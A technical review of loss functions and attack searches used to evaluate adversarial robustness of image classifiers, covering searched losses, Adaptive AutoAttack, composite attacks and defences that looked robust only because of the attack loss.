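*Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) represents each candidate loss as a tree. Its leaves are the logits, the true label (a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others) and the constants 0 and 1. Every other node applies one of 12 operations: addition, multiplication, negation, absolute value, reciprocal, square root, square, exponential, logarithm, maximum, sum or softmax. If the tree produces one number per class, the program adds them up. The tree for cross-entropy multiplies the softmax probabilities by the label, sums the result, takes the logarithm and negates it.

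The search uses genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by selection and random variation:

1. Generate 100 random trees, each at most 25 levels deep.
2. Run ten steps of PGD with each formula on 1,000 images. The formula's score is the share of images that the classifier then gets wrong. A formula that gives infinite or undefined values scores zero.
3. Draw three formulas at random and keep the one with the highest score. Repeat this to choose the parents of the next generation.
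4. Swap branches between pairs of parents with a probability of 0.5, and change random parts of a tree with a probability of 0.3.
5. Return to step 2, for 50 generations in all.

The score is the classification error itself, which a genetic search can use because it needs no gradient.

One search tries about 5,000 formulas, which takes up to 50 million PGD steps. AutoAttack would need roughly as much computation for 10,000 test images if it had to run every attack on every image. Xia and colleagues ran 15 searches on each of six CIFAR-10 models, and 65 of the 90 searches found a loss stronger than the best hand-made one.

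The best loss from the searches was stronger than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all ten adversarially trained models tested, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, with 100 steps per attack.

### What a discovered formula rewards

Xia and colleagues simplified the best results into five formulas, BS1 to BS5. The first is

BS1 = Σ exp( 10 · p_i / p_max )   (sum over all classes i)

where p_max is the highest softmax probability. The class with that probability always contributes exp(10), or about 22,000. Every other class contributes between 1 and 22,000, depending on how close its probability is to the highest. The loss therefore rewards bringing the other classes level with the leader, and the exponential makes the last part of the approach worth far more than the first.

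While the classifier is right, the leader is the true class y. With u_j = p_j / p_y = exp(z_j − z_y), the gradient is

∇BS1 = Σ 10 u_j exp(10 u_j) ∇(z_j − z_y)   (sum over the wrong classes j)

This gradient has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient, with different weights. Far from the boundary, every u_j is tiny, so exp(10 u_j) is close to 1 and the relative weights match those of cross-entropy. Near the boundary, the exponential increases the runner-up's relative weight.

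The next table shows the effect on an image whose wrong classes have logits of 4, 3.5 and 3.5. The true class's logit falls from 10 to 4.1 during the attack.

| Loss | Runner-up's share, true logit 10 | Runner-up's share, true logit 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45% | 45% |
| BS1 | 45% | 97% |
| BS2 | 45% | 85% |
| MIFPE (rescaled cross-entropy) | 35% | 99% |
| Margin loss | 100% | 100% |

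BS2 is exp(−m), where m is the highest softmax probability computed from the adjusted logits z + 2 · softmax(5z). While the classifier is correct, BS2 gives the same sign steps as the cross-entropy of those adjusted logits. The adjustment hardly changes the gradient when one class's logit is far above the rest, but it gives the runner-up more weight when the top two are close.

Both formulas thus spread the attack over several wrong classes at first, then concentrate it on one. MIFPE, which Yu and Xu designed by hand two years later, follows the same pattern, as does switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss during an attack. The searched losses therefore add to the margin loss a schedule for how many wrong classes to target, but a reader has to work out that schedule from the gradient.

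Neither formula contains the true label. If the first class is the true one, the classifier is right for the logits (4.1, 4, 3.5, 3.5) and wrong for (4, 4.1, 3.5, 3.5), but BS1 has the same value for both. Once an image is misclassified, BS1 pulls it back towards the decision boundary, so an attack should save any misclassified image it finds. The margin loss keeps rising as the wrong class's logit moves further above the true class's, so it doesn't pull the image back.

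This casts doubt on one of Xia and colleagues' explanations for their results. They plotted several losses around images from one model and suggest that the searched losses follow the 0-or-1 error more closely than hand-made ones and are easier for PGD to maximise. But BS5, one of the two searched losses they plotted, also lacks the label, so its value does not depend on whether the model's answer is right. They also chose images on which the hand-made loss had failed and the searched one had succeeded, so the plots would probably favour the searched loss whatever the cause. The second explanation, that these losses are easier to maximise, fits the formulas better.

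### The test on seven unseen models

Xia and colleagues tested the five formulas on seven CIFAR-10 models that were not used in the search, because a formula that works only on the model used to find it would require a new search for every evaluation. They ran PGD and APGD for 100 steps each at radii of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, for a total of 210 results.

Only three of the 210 were worse than the best hand-made loss, by at most 0.12 points, and all three were on the same model at the largest radius. The best searched loss beat the best hand-made one by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The search had used ten steps at 8/255 for its CIFAR-10 models of this kind, so the formulas also carried over to longer attacks and larger radii.

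The hand-designed losses in the comparison were all untargeted, which limits what this result shows. On a model from fast adversarial training, the best searched loss lowered robust accuracy from 45.91% to 43.61%. MIFPE, a hand-designed loss, reached 43.57% on what appears to be the same model, also in 100 steps, so hand design has caught up with the searched losses at least on that model.

### Searching for a whole attack

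An expert who tests a new defence usually adapts an existing attack to it by changing the loss, tuning the settings or replacing a part of the network that blocks the gradient. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates this work with a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches over all three kinds of change.

The tool chooses among five existing losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, the negative of the true class's logit, and the squared distance between two sets of logits. Each has three versions: untargeted, targeted, and the difference between the two. All except cross-entropy can use either logits or probabilities, so there are 27 combinations. The tool also chooses among eight attacks, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and sets their parameters, such as the number of steps.

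Some defences contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression of the input. The tool can remove a layer whose output has the same dimensions as its input. It can also keep the layer in the forward pass and replace it in the backward pass with a differentiable substitute, either the identity function or one of two small networks that learn to imitate the layer. An image generated using the altered network counts as a successful attack only if it also fools the original network.

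The search begins with these network changes, testing each with APGD on cross-entropy. It then builds a sequence of three attacks:

1. Try 64 attack configurations on 100 images, using the results so far to propose the next configuration.
2. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one configuration is left.
3. Add it to the sequence, set aside the images it breaks and search for the next attack on those that remain.

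On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, its results were close to AutoAttack's, and it usually took about half the time. On five leading adversarially trained models, the difference was at most 0.08 points.

### How much did the choice of loss matter?

To measure this, Yao and colleagues repeated the search on nine defences with only two losses, untargeted cross-entropy and minus the true class's logit. The search score fell by 3% on average. The tool computes this score during the search, and it is not the same as robust accuracy on the full test set. The average is also a poor guide to the effect on any single defence.

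Choices other than the loss mattered at least as much. Tuning the other settings while keeping each attack's loss fixed lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and by up to 17.7, compared with the best of four attacks at their default settings. On another defence, removing one layer that obscured the gradient produced most of a 10-point gain.

The first attack in each sequence is the most informative about losses, because later choices can be arbitrary when no breakable images are left. This attack used the margin loss on nine defences, the negated logit of the true class on six, DLR on five and cross-entropy on two. On the remaining two it was FAB, which has its own objective. One of the two cross-entropy choices was targeted. The other was the difference between a targeted and an untargeted cross-entropy, which is just a logit difference, so plain untargeted cross-entropy never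 came first.

Yao and colleagues question the use of cross-entropy as the default loss because the search rarely picked it. The counts are weaker evidence than they look. Cross-entropy appears in only three of the 27 combinations, so choosing among them at random would also have picked it about two or three times.

The best loss can also depend on other parts of the defence. Against Hu and colleagues' detector of adversarial examples, the tool selected PGD with a targeted version of the loss that uses a single class's probability. Yao and colleagues explain that this relatively weak attack avoids overconfident predictions, which the detector would have caught. Robust accuracy was 3.07% under this attack and 6.25% under AutoAttack.

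### Searching over sequences of attacks

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) searches for a chain of attacks in which each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. A projection between stages keeps the total change inside the ball. In Adaptive AutoAttack's sequences, each attack instead starts afresh on the images that earlier attacks failed to fool.

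For L-infinity attacks, each place in the chain can hold one of six attacks or an empty step, with eight possible radii and eight step counts for each. A chain of three therefore has about 90 million versions. Mao and colleagues searched them with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that can pursue several goals at once, in this case low robust accuracy and few gradient computations. The search took three GPU-days. The best chain it found lowered one model's robust accuracy to 49.18%, against 52.09% for the best of 100 random chains, but the search also tested about four times as many chains. *A3D* (2022) again found NSGA-II better than random search for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10.

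The loss varies only with the choice of attack. The best chain for CIFAR-10 ran MultiTargeted with 50 steps per class, MultiTargeted again with 25, and then PGD on the margin loss for 125 steps. This chain contains no cross-entropy, because MultiTargeted maximises logit differences, yet Mao and colleagues say that the margin loss assists cross-entropy-based attacks in it. Their ImageNet chain did end with cross-entropy.

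All three searches tested the same CIFAR-10 model, which its developers had trained with additional unlabelled images, at a radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best hand-made untargeted loss, 100 steps | 60.60% |
| Best searched loss, 100 steps (Xia and colleagues) | 59.80% |
| AutoAttack | 59.53% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack (Yao and colleagues) | 59.51% |
| Chain found on another model (Mao and colleagues) | 59.45% |
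| Chain found on this model (Mao and colleagues) | 59.38% |

The searched formula closed about three-quarters of the gap between the hand-made losses and AutoAttack in a single run. The larger searches gained at most 0.15 points over AutoAttack. The chain gained more on ImageNet, where it lowered the robust accuracy of two L-infinity models by about two points more than AutoAttack did.

### What a search can overfit

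Any adversarial examples that an overfitted attack finds are still real. But if an evaluator reuses the attack on a different model, it may be weak there and make that model look more robust than it is.

Within one family of defences, this risk seems small. Xia and colleagues' formulas worked on unseen models. Mao and colleagues applied a chain found on one adversarially trained network to three other architectures and three other data sets, and a new search improved on it by at most 0.17 points.

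Losses found by search are much less certain to transfer across families of defence. Every model in the loss search came from adversarial training, and cross-entropy already worked fairly well on all of them, so the search did little to favour losses that work on saturated networks. Each weight in BS1 contains p_j / p_y as a factor, so its gradient underflows on saturated networks, as cross-entropy's does. The plain margin loss would be the better choice there. Mao and colleagues also give no guarantee that their chains transfer to other kinds of defence.

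How the models were trained may also have affected the result. Adversarial training can make a network resist mainly the loss used in training, as Yao and colleagues also note, so a search on such networks would favor losses partly because they differ from that one. If developers began to train against BS1, its advantage might shrink.

### Attacks written by language models

Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that full automation could not produce truly new attacks. Language models have since automated more of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives language-model agents the code of published defences and asks them to produce adversarial images. The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent breaks a defence if it lowers accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

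The agents worked in four steps: run the defended network, make it differentiable, take one gradient step and extend this to an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences, completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. It therefore failed on 29 defences before an attack loss could matter. Carlini and colleagues attribute its later failures to gradients that did not lead towards adversarial examples. A better loss might have prevented some of these failures, but the benchmark does not test that separately.

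In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

Two papers from 2026 use automation or language models for attacks, but neither searches for a classifier loss. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research discovered state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models rather than image classifiers. *DarkLLM* (2026) replaces the usual optimisation with a language model that turns written instructions into changes to an image.

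A language model would fit naturally into the genetic search for formulas. It could suggest new formulas in place of random swaps and mutations, since a program can score any proposed loss by running PGD with it. Scoring the suggestions on saturated networks as well as adversarially trained ones would correct the main gap in the 2021 search.

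## Which defences looked robust only because of the attack loss?

Some published defences kept most of their accuracy under attacks on cross-entropy but lost much or all of it when an evaluator changed the loss. Croce and Hein tested 49 models with AutoAttack, and 13 had robust accuracy more than 10 points below what their original papers claimed. For eight of those 13, robust accuracy was 13 to 90 points higher under one APGD run on cross-entropy than under APGD with targeted DLR. For the other five, the difference was under 8 points, so those claims failed mainly for reasons other than the loss. One of those five networks, for example, has a discontinuous output, which makes gradients unreliable whatever the loss.

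No single replacement for cross-entropy would have exposed every weak defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences in 2020 with attacks that used nine different objectives, by Yao and colleagues' count. All these models are now outdated, but a defence from 2026 also looked robust only because of the attack loss.

### Defensive distillation: very large logits

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

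p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)   (sum over all classes j)

The training has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 input values. They took 100 images from each data set and aimed each one at all nine wrong classes. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. These targeted success rates don't convert directly into robust accuracy. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points.

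Their explanation was that distillation makes the network smoother. For fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of the softmax, and they expected the network to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. Their measurements seemed to support this. The average gradient component was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the ordinary network, but for 7,908 on the network distilled at a temperature of 100.

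Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T. Training rewards confident answers after this division, so the network learns logits about T times larger. Setting the temperature to 1 at test time removes the division, and the softmax receives the large logits directly. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. Logits this large saturate the softmax, which produces the tiny gradients that had looked like smoothness, and most of the wrong classes' probabilities underflow in 32-bit arithmetic.

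Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two small changes to how it picks pixels, the attack reached the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack on an ordinary network reached 86% and needed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

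In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks using the logit margin as the loss, and the networks predicted the target class every time, under all three distance measures. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average L-infinity change the attack needed from 0.013 to 0.023, though 0.023 is still well within the customary radius of 8/255 (about 0.031).

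Saturation does not fully explain why attacks fail on distilled networks. A version of the few-pixel attack that works on the logits also failed. Carlini and Wagner note that this version gives all the other classes' logits equal weight, so it can reject a useful pixel because of a change in a class that has no chance of becoming the predicted class, and that larger logits magnify this flaw. But multiplying every logit by 100 would not change how the attack ranks the pixels, so distillation must also change the logits in some less uniform way. Carlini and Wagner also report that dividing the logits did not make the single-step fast gradient sign method succeed, and say that they cannot explain why.

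Saturation should do little harm at the start of a targeted attack. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) finds that simple targeted methods older than Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation, and argues that distillation cannot stop targeted attacks. Yet Carlini and Wagner found zero gradients with an early targeted attack that used cross-entropy. The results may differ because of how the software computes the loss. If a program computes the softmax before taking the logarithm, the target probability can underflow to zero, which loses the gradient. Computing the log-probability directly from the logits keeps it.

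### Fixed class centres

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Pang, Xu and colleagues used a training loss without a softmax. Each class k has a fixed centre μ_k in the network's feature space, and training minimises the squared distance between an image's feature vector h and the centre of its true class. The trained network can still return softmax probabilities.

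Croce and Hein tested two networks with this loss. They also tested another defence, by Taghanaki and colleagues, that passes a network's features through a kernel function. The table gives results for one run of APGD on cross-entropy and for one run per target class with DLR.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centres, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
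| Fixed centres with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% |
| Kernel mapping, MNIST | 98.86% | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% |

The loss is most clearly at fault in the first row. The cross-entropy attack failed on about 96% of the images that the network had classified correctly, although every one of them had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. Extra computation barely helped, as every version of PGD and APGD on cross-entropy still left accuracy above 85% with five restarts. With the margin loss, the same versions left accuracy below 2%, so breaking the defence did not require nine targets either. Even Square Attack's random search lowered accuracy to 35.82%. Pang and colleagues claimed 31.4%, far below the 89.48% left by the cross-entropy attack, so they must have used a stronger attack than plain cross-entropy PGD, though still not a strong enough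 one.

The geometry may be part of the reason. Suppose that the logit of class k is minus the squared distance from h to μ_k, and that the ten centres have equal length and are evenly spaced around the origin. When h is at the true class's centre, μ_y, all nine wrong classes have the same logit. Cross-entropy then weights them equally, which moves h straight towards the origin. The margin loss uses only one wrong class and moves h towards that class's centre. The decision boundary is about a third further away in the cross-entropy direction than in the margin direction. That difference seems too small to explain a gap of 89 points, so saturation or some other fault in the gradient probably contributes.

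Adversarial training gave the second network some real robustness and reduced cross-entropy's error to 13.6 points. The margin loss reduced the kernel defence's accuracy to 0.00% at every step size Croce and Hein tried.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing: a different fault

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed several ways of constraining a classifier's logits. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training when the logits of an image and its attacked version differ. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The last two methods don't need attacked images, so they take much less computation than adversarial training.

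Kannan and colleagues claimed that adversarial logit pairing achieved 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks at a radius of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the released model, and their attack reached its target class on 98.6% of images. They still used PGD and mainly increased the number of steps. Going from the default 20 steps to 100 already cut accuracy significantly, and their own attack ran for up to 1,000. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that their figures came from models they had not released.

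Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with all three methods. These are the robust accuracies on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with steps of 0.01 in the first column of results and about 0.2 in the other two:

| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
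|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, otherwise clean training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing lost nearly all their apparent robustness, while adversarial logit pairing remained about as robust as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, stronger attack settings reduced logit squeezing's accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 1.7%.

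The evidence suggests that these defences looked robust because the attacks searched poorly, although researchers often blame the loss. Both groups broke them by changing the number of steps, the step size or the number of starts, without replacing the loss. Mosbach and colleagues plotted cross-entropy around individual images and found many local maxima. On some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error. Small logits also rule out the saturation that protected distilled networks. A margin attack might have needed fewer starts, but neither paper tests this.

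A later paper supporting the idea, *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), tried to show that squeezing does not merely disable PGD. Accuracy under attack fell to 14.48% when the radius was raised to 50/255, and to 0.22% at 150/255. This evidence is weak because an attacker can turn any picture a uniform grey at 150/255. The results show that PGD still works to some degree, but not that it finds the errors within a small radius.

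The effect of an attack's starting point can also be mistaken for an effect of its loss. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that Carlini and Wagner's original attack broke networks trained with label smoothing, while two adversarially trained networks kept some robustness. But changing the starting point weakened the attack, and the paper concludes that the starting point was the key to its success.

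### Training that resists one attack direction

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the altered images that the training attack produces. It can do this by correcting the errors around an image or by steering the attack away from them. Suppose an attack can move an image left or right, and the model misclassifies the image at both ends of that range. If cross-entropy rises to the right, the training attack always goes right, and training corrects the errors there. While the slope still points right, the errors on the left don't add to the training loss. An evaluator who then uses cross-entropy repeats the training attack and finds no errors. An attack using a loss that weights the wrong classes differently may go left and find the remaining errors.

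This account fits the earlier case, where accuracy rose under cross-entropy but fell under the margin loss as the training radius grew. The escape would not work with two classes, because the gradients of both losses would then point in the same direction.

Several defences from 2019 and 2020 change the attack used in training. Feature scattering alters a batch of images so that their features move away from those of the clean batch. Adversarial interpolation moves an image's features towards those of another image and adjusts the label to match. Bilateral adversarial training alters both the image and the label. Sensible adversarial training limits how far the training attack may push an image past the decision boundary. The table shows robust accuracy under APGD from Croce and Hein, with the Mądry group's network for comparison.

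| Defence | Claimed | Cross-entropy, one run | Margin loss, five runs | DLR, five runs | Targeted DLR, nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 51.6% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 64.4% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Bilateral training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 63.8% | 36.58% | 29.73% |
| Sensible training | 57.23% | 56.64% | 53.0% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
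| Mądry group's network | 47.04% | 44.75% | 45.6% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

(Ma and colleagues' figures for bilateral training, given earlier, are different, probably because they tested another network.)

The accuracies claimed for the four defences are within 4 points of those measured with the cross-entropy attack, which suggests that their developers relied on attacks of about that strength. Repeating the cross-entropy attack would not have exposed the problem, since five runs lowered accuracy by only about 2 points more than one run did. Ranking defences by cross-entropy can also be misleading, as all four are 12 to 27 points more accurate than the Mądry group's network under that attack but less accurate under targeted DLR.

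Cross-entropy was only one reason these defences looked robust. With five runs each, switching to the margin loss lowered accuracy by about 10 points for feature scattering but by only 2 to 5 for the others. An evaluator who added the margin loss would still have accepted most of the robustness claimed for adversarial interpolation. Trying nine target classes instead of using untargeted DLR lowered accuracy by another 7 to 12 points.

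Larger steps also made the attacks stronger. When the step size rose from a tenth of the radius to twice the radius, the bilateral network's accuracy under PGD fell from 54.84% to 35.15% with untargeted DLR and from 69.63% to 61.03% with cross-entropy. These networks therefore resist most attacks that follow a local gradient in small steps, whichever untargeted loss is used. Training to resist cross-entropy explains only part of why they looked robust.

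Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) could build the same bias into the weighting of training images. It counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify each image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. An image on which PGD with cross-entropy fails gets little weight, even if a margin attack would succeed immediately, so training would do less to correct the weaknesses that the cross-entropy attack misses.

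### Input masking in 2026

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, describe a method that needs no adversarial training. They start from a network with ordinary training and continue to train it on partly masked images. For each image that the network misclassifies, or classifies with a confidence below 0.2, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels.
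2. Multiply each pixel value by its gradient component, after scaling both to a common size within each colour channel.
3. Replace the pixels with the largest products by random values, with soft edges around the replaced areas.
4. Train on the cross-entropy of the masked image.

At test time the network receives ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues see the products as a measure of how strongly the input and its gradient are linked, and they use masking to test their theory that this link makes a network fragile. Their second experiment adds a penalty on the variance of the logits:

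penalty ∝ (1/K) Σ (z_j − z̄)²   (sum over all K classes j)

where z̄ is the mean logit. For the logits (10, 4, 1, 0) the variance is about 15, and multiplying the logits by 10 raises it to about 1,500, so the penalty mostly discourages large logits. After a few epochs, another term pulls the network's output on the masked image towards its output on a blank image of the same average brightness.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is there for reference.

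| Network | Training | PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18 | Masking | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18 | Masking and logit penalty | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ViT-Tiny | TRADES | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |
| ViT-Tiny | Masking | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny | Masking and logit penalty | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |
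| EfficientNet-B0 | TRADES | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking and logit penalty | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |

The masked ResNet-18's 77.55% is suspiciously high for a small network that never trained on attacked images. It exceeds the 75.28% that the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 figures kept under AutoAttack. Attacks using the DLR loss remove almost all of this apparent robustness. Zhang and colleagues report the discrepancy and call masking a test of their theory, not a complete defence. In their view, it closes the channel that cross-entropy attacks exploit but leaves another open.

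The logit penalty raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under DLR from 1.28% to 43.29%, slightly above TRADES, but its accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy fell from 77.02% to 36.92%. An attacker can use either loss, so the network's robust accuracy is at most the lower figure, and counting only images that survive both attacks could reduce it further. By this measure, the network is about 5 points weaker than TRADES. ViT-Tiny and EfficientNet-B0 are also weaker than their TRADES versions, by about 18 and 6 points respectively.

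Saturation might explain the pattern better than a separate channel does. Masking could drive the network towards very large logits, which weaken cross-entropy attacks without affecting DLR. The penalty would then shrink those logits, which would explain why cross-entropy attacks recovered. Dividing the masked network's logits by a constant before the attack would test this.

The figures with the penalty may also be too high. With the same loss, 20 steps of PGD left the ResNet-18 with 62.71% accuracy and APGD left it with 36.92%, so the result depends heavily on the search method. TRADES shows no such gap. Penalising the logits is also similar to logit squeezing, a defence that attacks broke only with large steps and many restarts. Zhang and colleagues used APGD on two losses and did not run the full AutoAttack.

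### Where cross-entropy was the better loss

Cross-entropy is sometimes a more effective attack loss than DLR. Among randomised defences, its lead was largest on a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that also works as a generative model. They had reported 19.8% robust accuracy for its least random version. Croce and Hein lowered this to 12.63% with untargeted DLR and to 7.19% with cross-entropy.

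Randomness, the usual explanation, may not be the reason for cross-entropy's lead. Croce and Hein attacked this version as if it were deterministic, because chance had little influence on its output, and reused the resulting images against two versions with more randomness. Cross-entropy led by 3.4 to 5.5 points on all three versions, at both radii tested. On the other randomised defences, where the attack averaged 20 gradients at every step, cross-entropy led by only 0.6 to 2.8 points.

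DLR can also do worse on fully deterministic networks. One defence from 2019 trains three networks together so that they assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. Its developers claimed 34.0% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.02. PGD with a step size of one tenth of the radius reduced this to 7.27% with cross-entropy, 7.12% with the margin loss and 15.83% with DLR. All three results disprove the claim, but an evaluator who used only DLR would have reported about twice the accuracy found with either of the other losses.

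### Random logit scaling and attacks that see only scores

A defender can also deliberately interfere with the attacker's loss. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) protects classifiers against attackers who cannot compute gradients but can submit images and read the resulting probabilities. The defence multiplies all the logits by a random positive number on each query. This leaves the predicted label, and therefore clean accuracy, unchanged, but the attacker can no longer reliably compare two images' scores.

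Square Attack and similar searches depend on that comparison. They make a random change and keep it if the true class's lead over the runner-up shrinks. A change that takes the logits from (10, 4, 1, 0) to (9, 5, 1, 0) cuts that lead from 6 to 4, but the table shows how the defence can mislead these searches.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (10, 4, 1, 0) | (9, 5, 1, 0) |
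| Random factor | 0.5 | 1 |
| True class's lead in probability | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DLR | −0.67 | −0.50 |

The lead appears to grow, so the search rejects a useful change. Dashtbani and colleagues report that their defence improves robustness against Square Attack by up to 80% in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They note that it gives no protection against attacks that use only the predicted label. It also would not stop an attacker with full access, who can read the logits before the scaling.

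A scale-independent objective should undo the scaling, at least in principle. If s is the random factor, the attacker sees probabilities p_i for which

log p_i − log p_j = s · (z_i − z_j)

The factor s cancels in any ratio of two such differences, so the attacker can compute DLR exactly from the logarithms of the three highest probabilities and of the true class's probability, and the last row of the table correctly shows progress. One query per image is enough. Dashtbani and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that averages over repeated queries, and find that it needs considerably more of them.

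The attacker would need several classes' probabilities to many decimal places. If the service rounds to four decimals, the example's third probability is 0.0001 at a factor of 1 and 0 at a factor of 2, and the ratio becomes useless. A service that returns only the top score would prevent the calculation, and with two classes the ratio gives no information beyond the label. Because an attacker can also improve DLR by lowering the third class's logit, a search on it might need more queries than one on the true margin, but the random factor would no longer affect it.

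An older defence of this type, AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers"), adjusts the logits without randomness so that the loss the attacker sees rises and falls like a sine curve, which traps the search in false minima. Dashtbani and colleagues defeat it without a new loss. Their attack reverses direction after a fixed number of failed attempts, climbs out of the false minimum and continues on the other side. This raises success rates by more than 35%.

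## Why does cross-entropy stall when an attack must transfer to another model?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the network they want to fool, the victim, can optimise the image on a network of their own, the surrogate, and then submit it to the victim. The attack has transferred if the victim makes the intended error. Moving the image just past the surrogate's decision boundary is seldom enough, because the victim's boundary lies elsewhere.

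Transfer is much harder when the attack must make the other model output one chosen class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, submitted 100 altered images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. For the images made with cross-entropy, the service's answers no longer included the true label in 51 cases, but they included the target label in only 7.

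### Saturation after success

In a targeted attack that minimises the target class's cross-entropy, CE_t, the weights in the gradient add up to 1 − p_t, where p_t is the target's predicted probability. This total starts close to 1, so saturation does no harm early on, but the total shrinks as the attack succeeds and p_t rises.

Suppose the attack has brought the surrogate's logits to (10, 4, 1, 0), where the first class is now the target. The other classes' total weight is only 0.0026. If the target's logit rises to 20, that total falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The target's lead over its strongest competitor grows from 6 to 16, which might carry the image across the victim's boundary, but the loss falls by less than 0.003. CE_t cannot fall below zero, so widening the lead further can barely reduce it.

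Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, observed such a limit on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 to which they had full access. When every step changed the image by the same total amount, raw cross-entropy gradients reached the target class fastest, in 55 steps on average, compared with 80 for maximising the target's logit and 95 for Carlini and Wagner's logit margin. After the image reached the target class, however, the target's logit levelled off under cross-entropy but kept rising when the attack maximised it directly.

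The limit also appeared when the attack used only the gradient's sign. Rounding explains the limit better than Ozbulak and colleagues' claim that a gradient below about 10⁻⁸ counts as zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Once the target's logit leads by about 17, 1 − p_t rounds to zero, so the attack stops raising that logit and only lowers the others.

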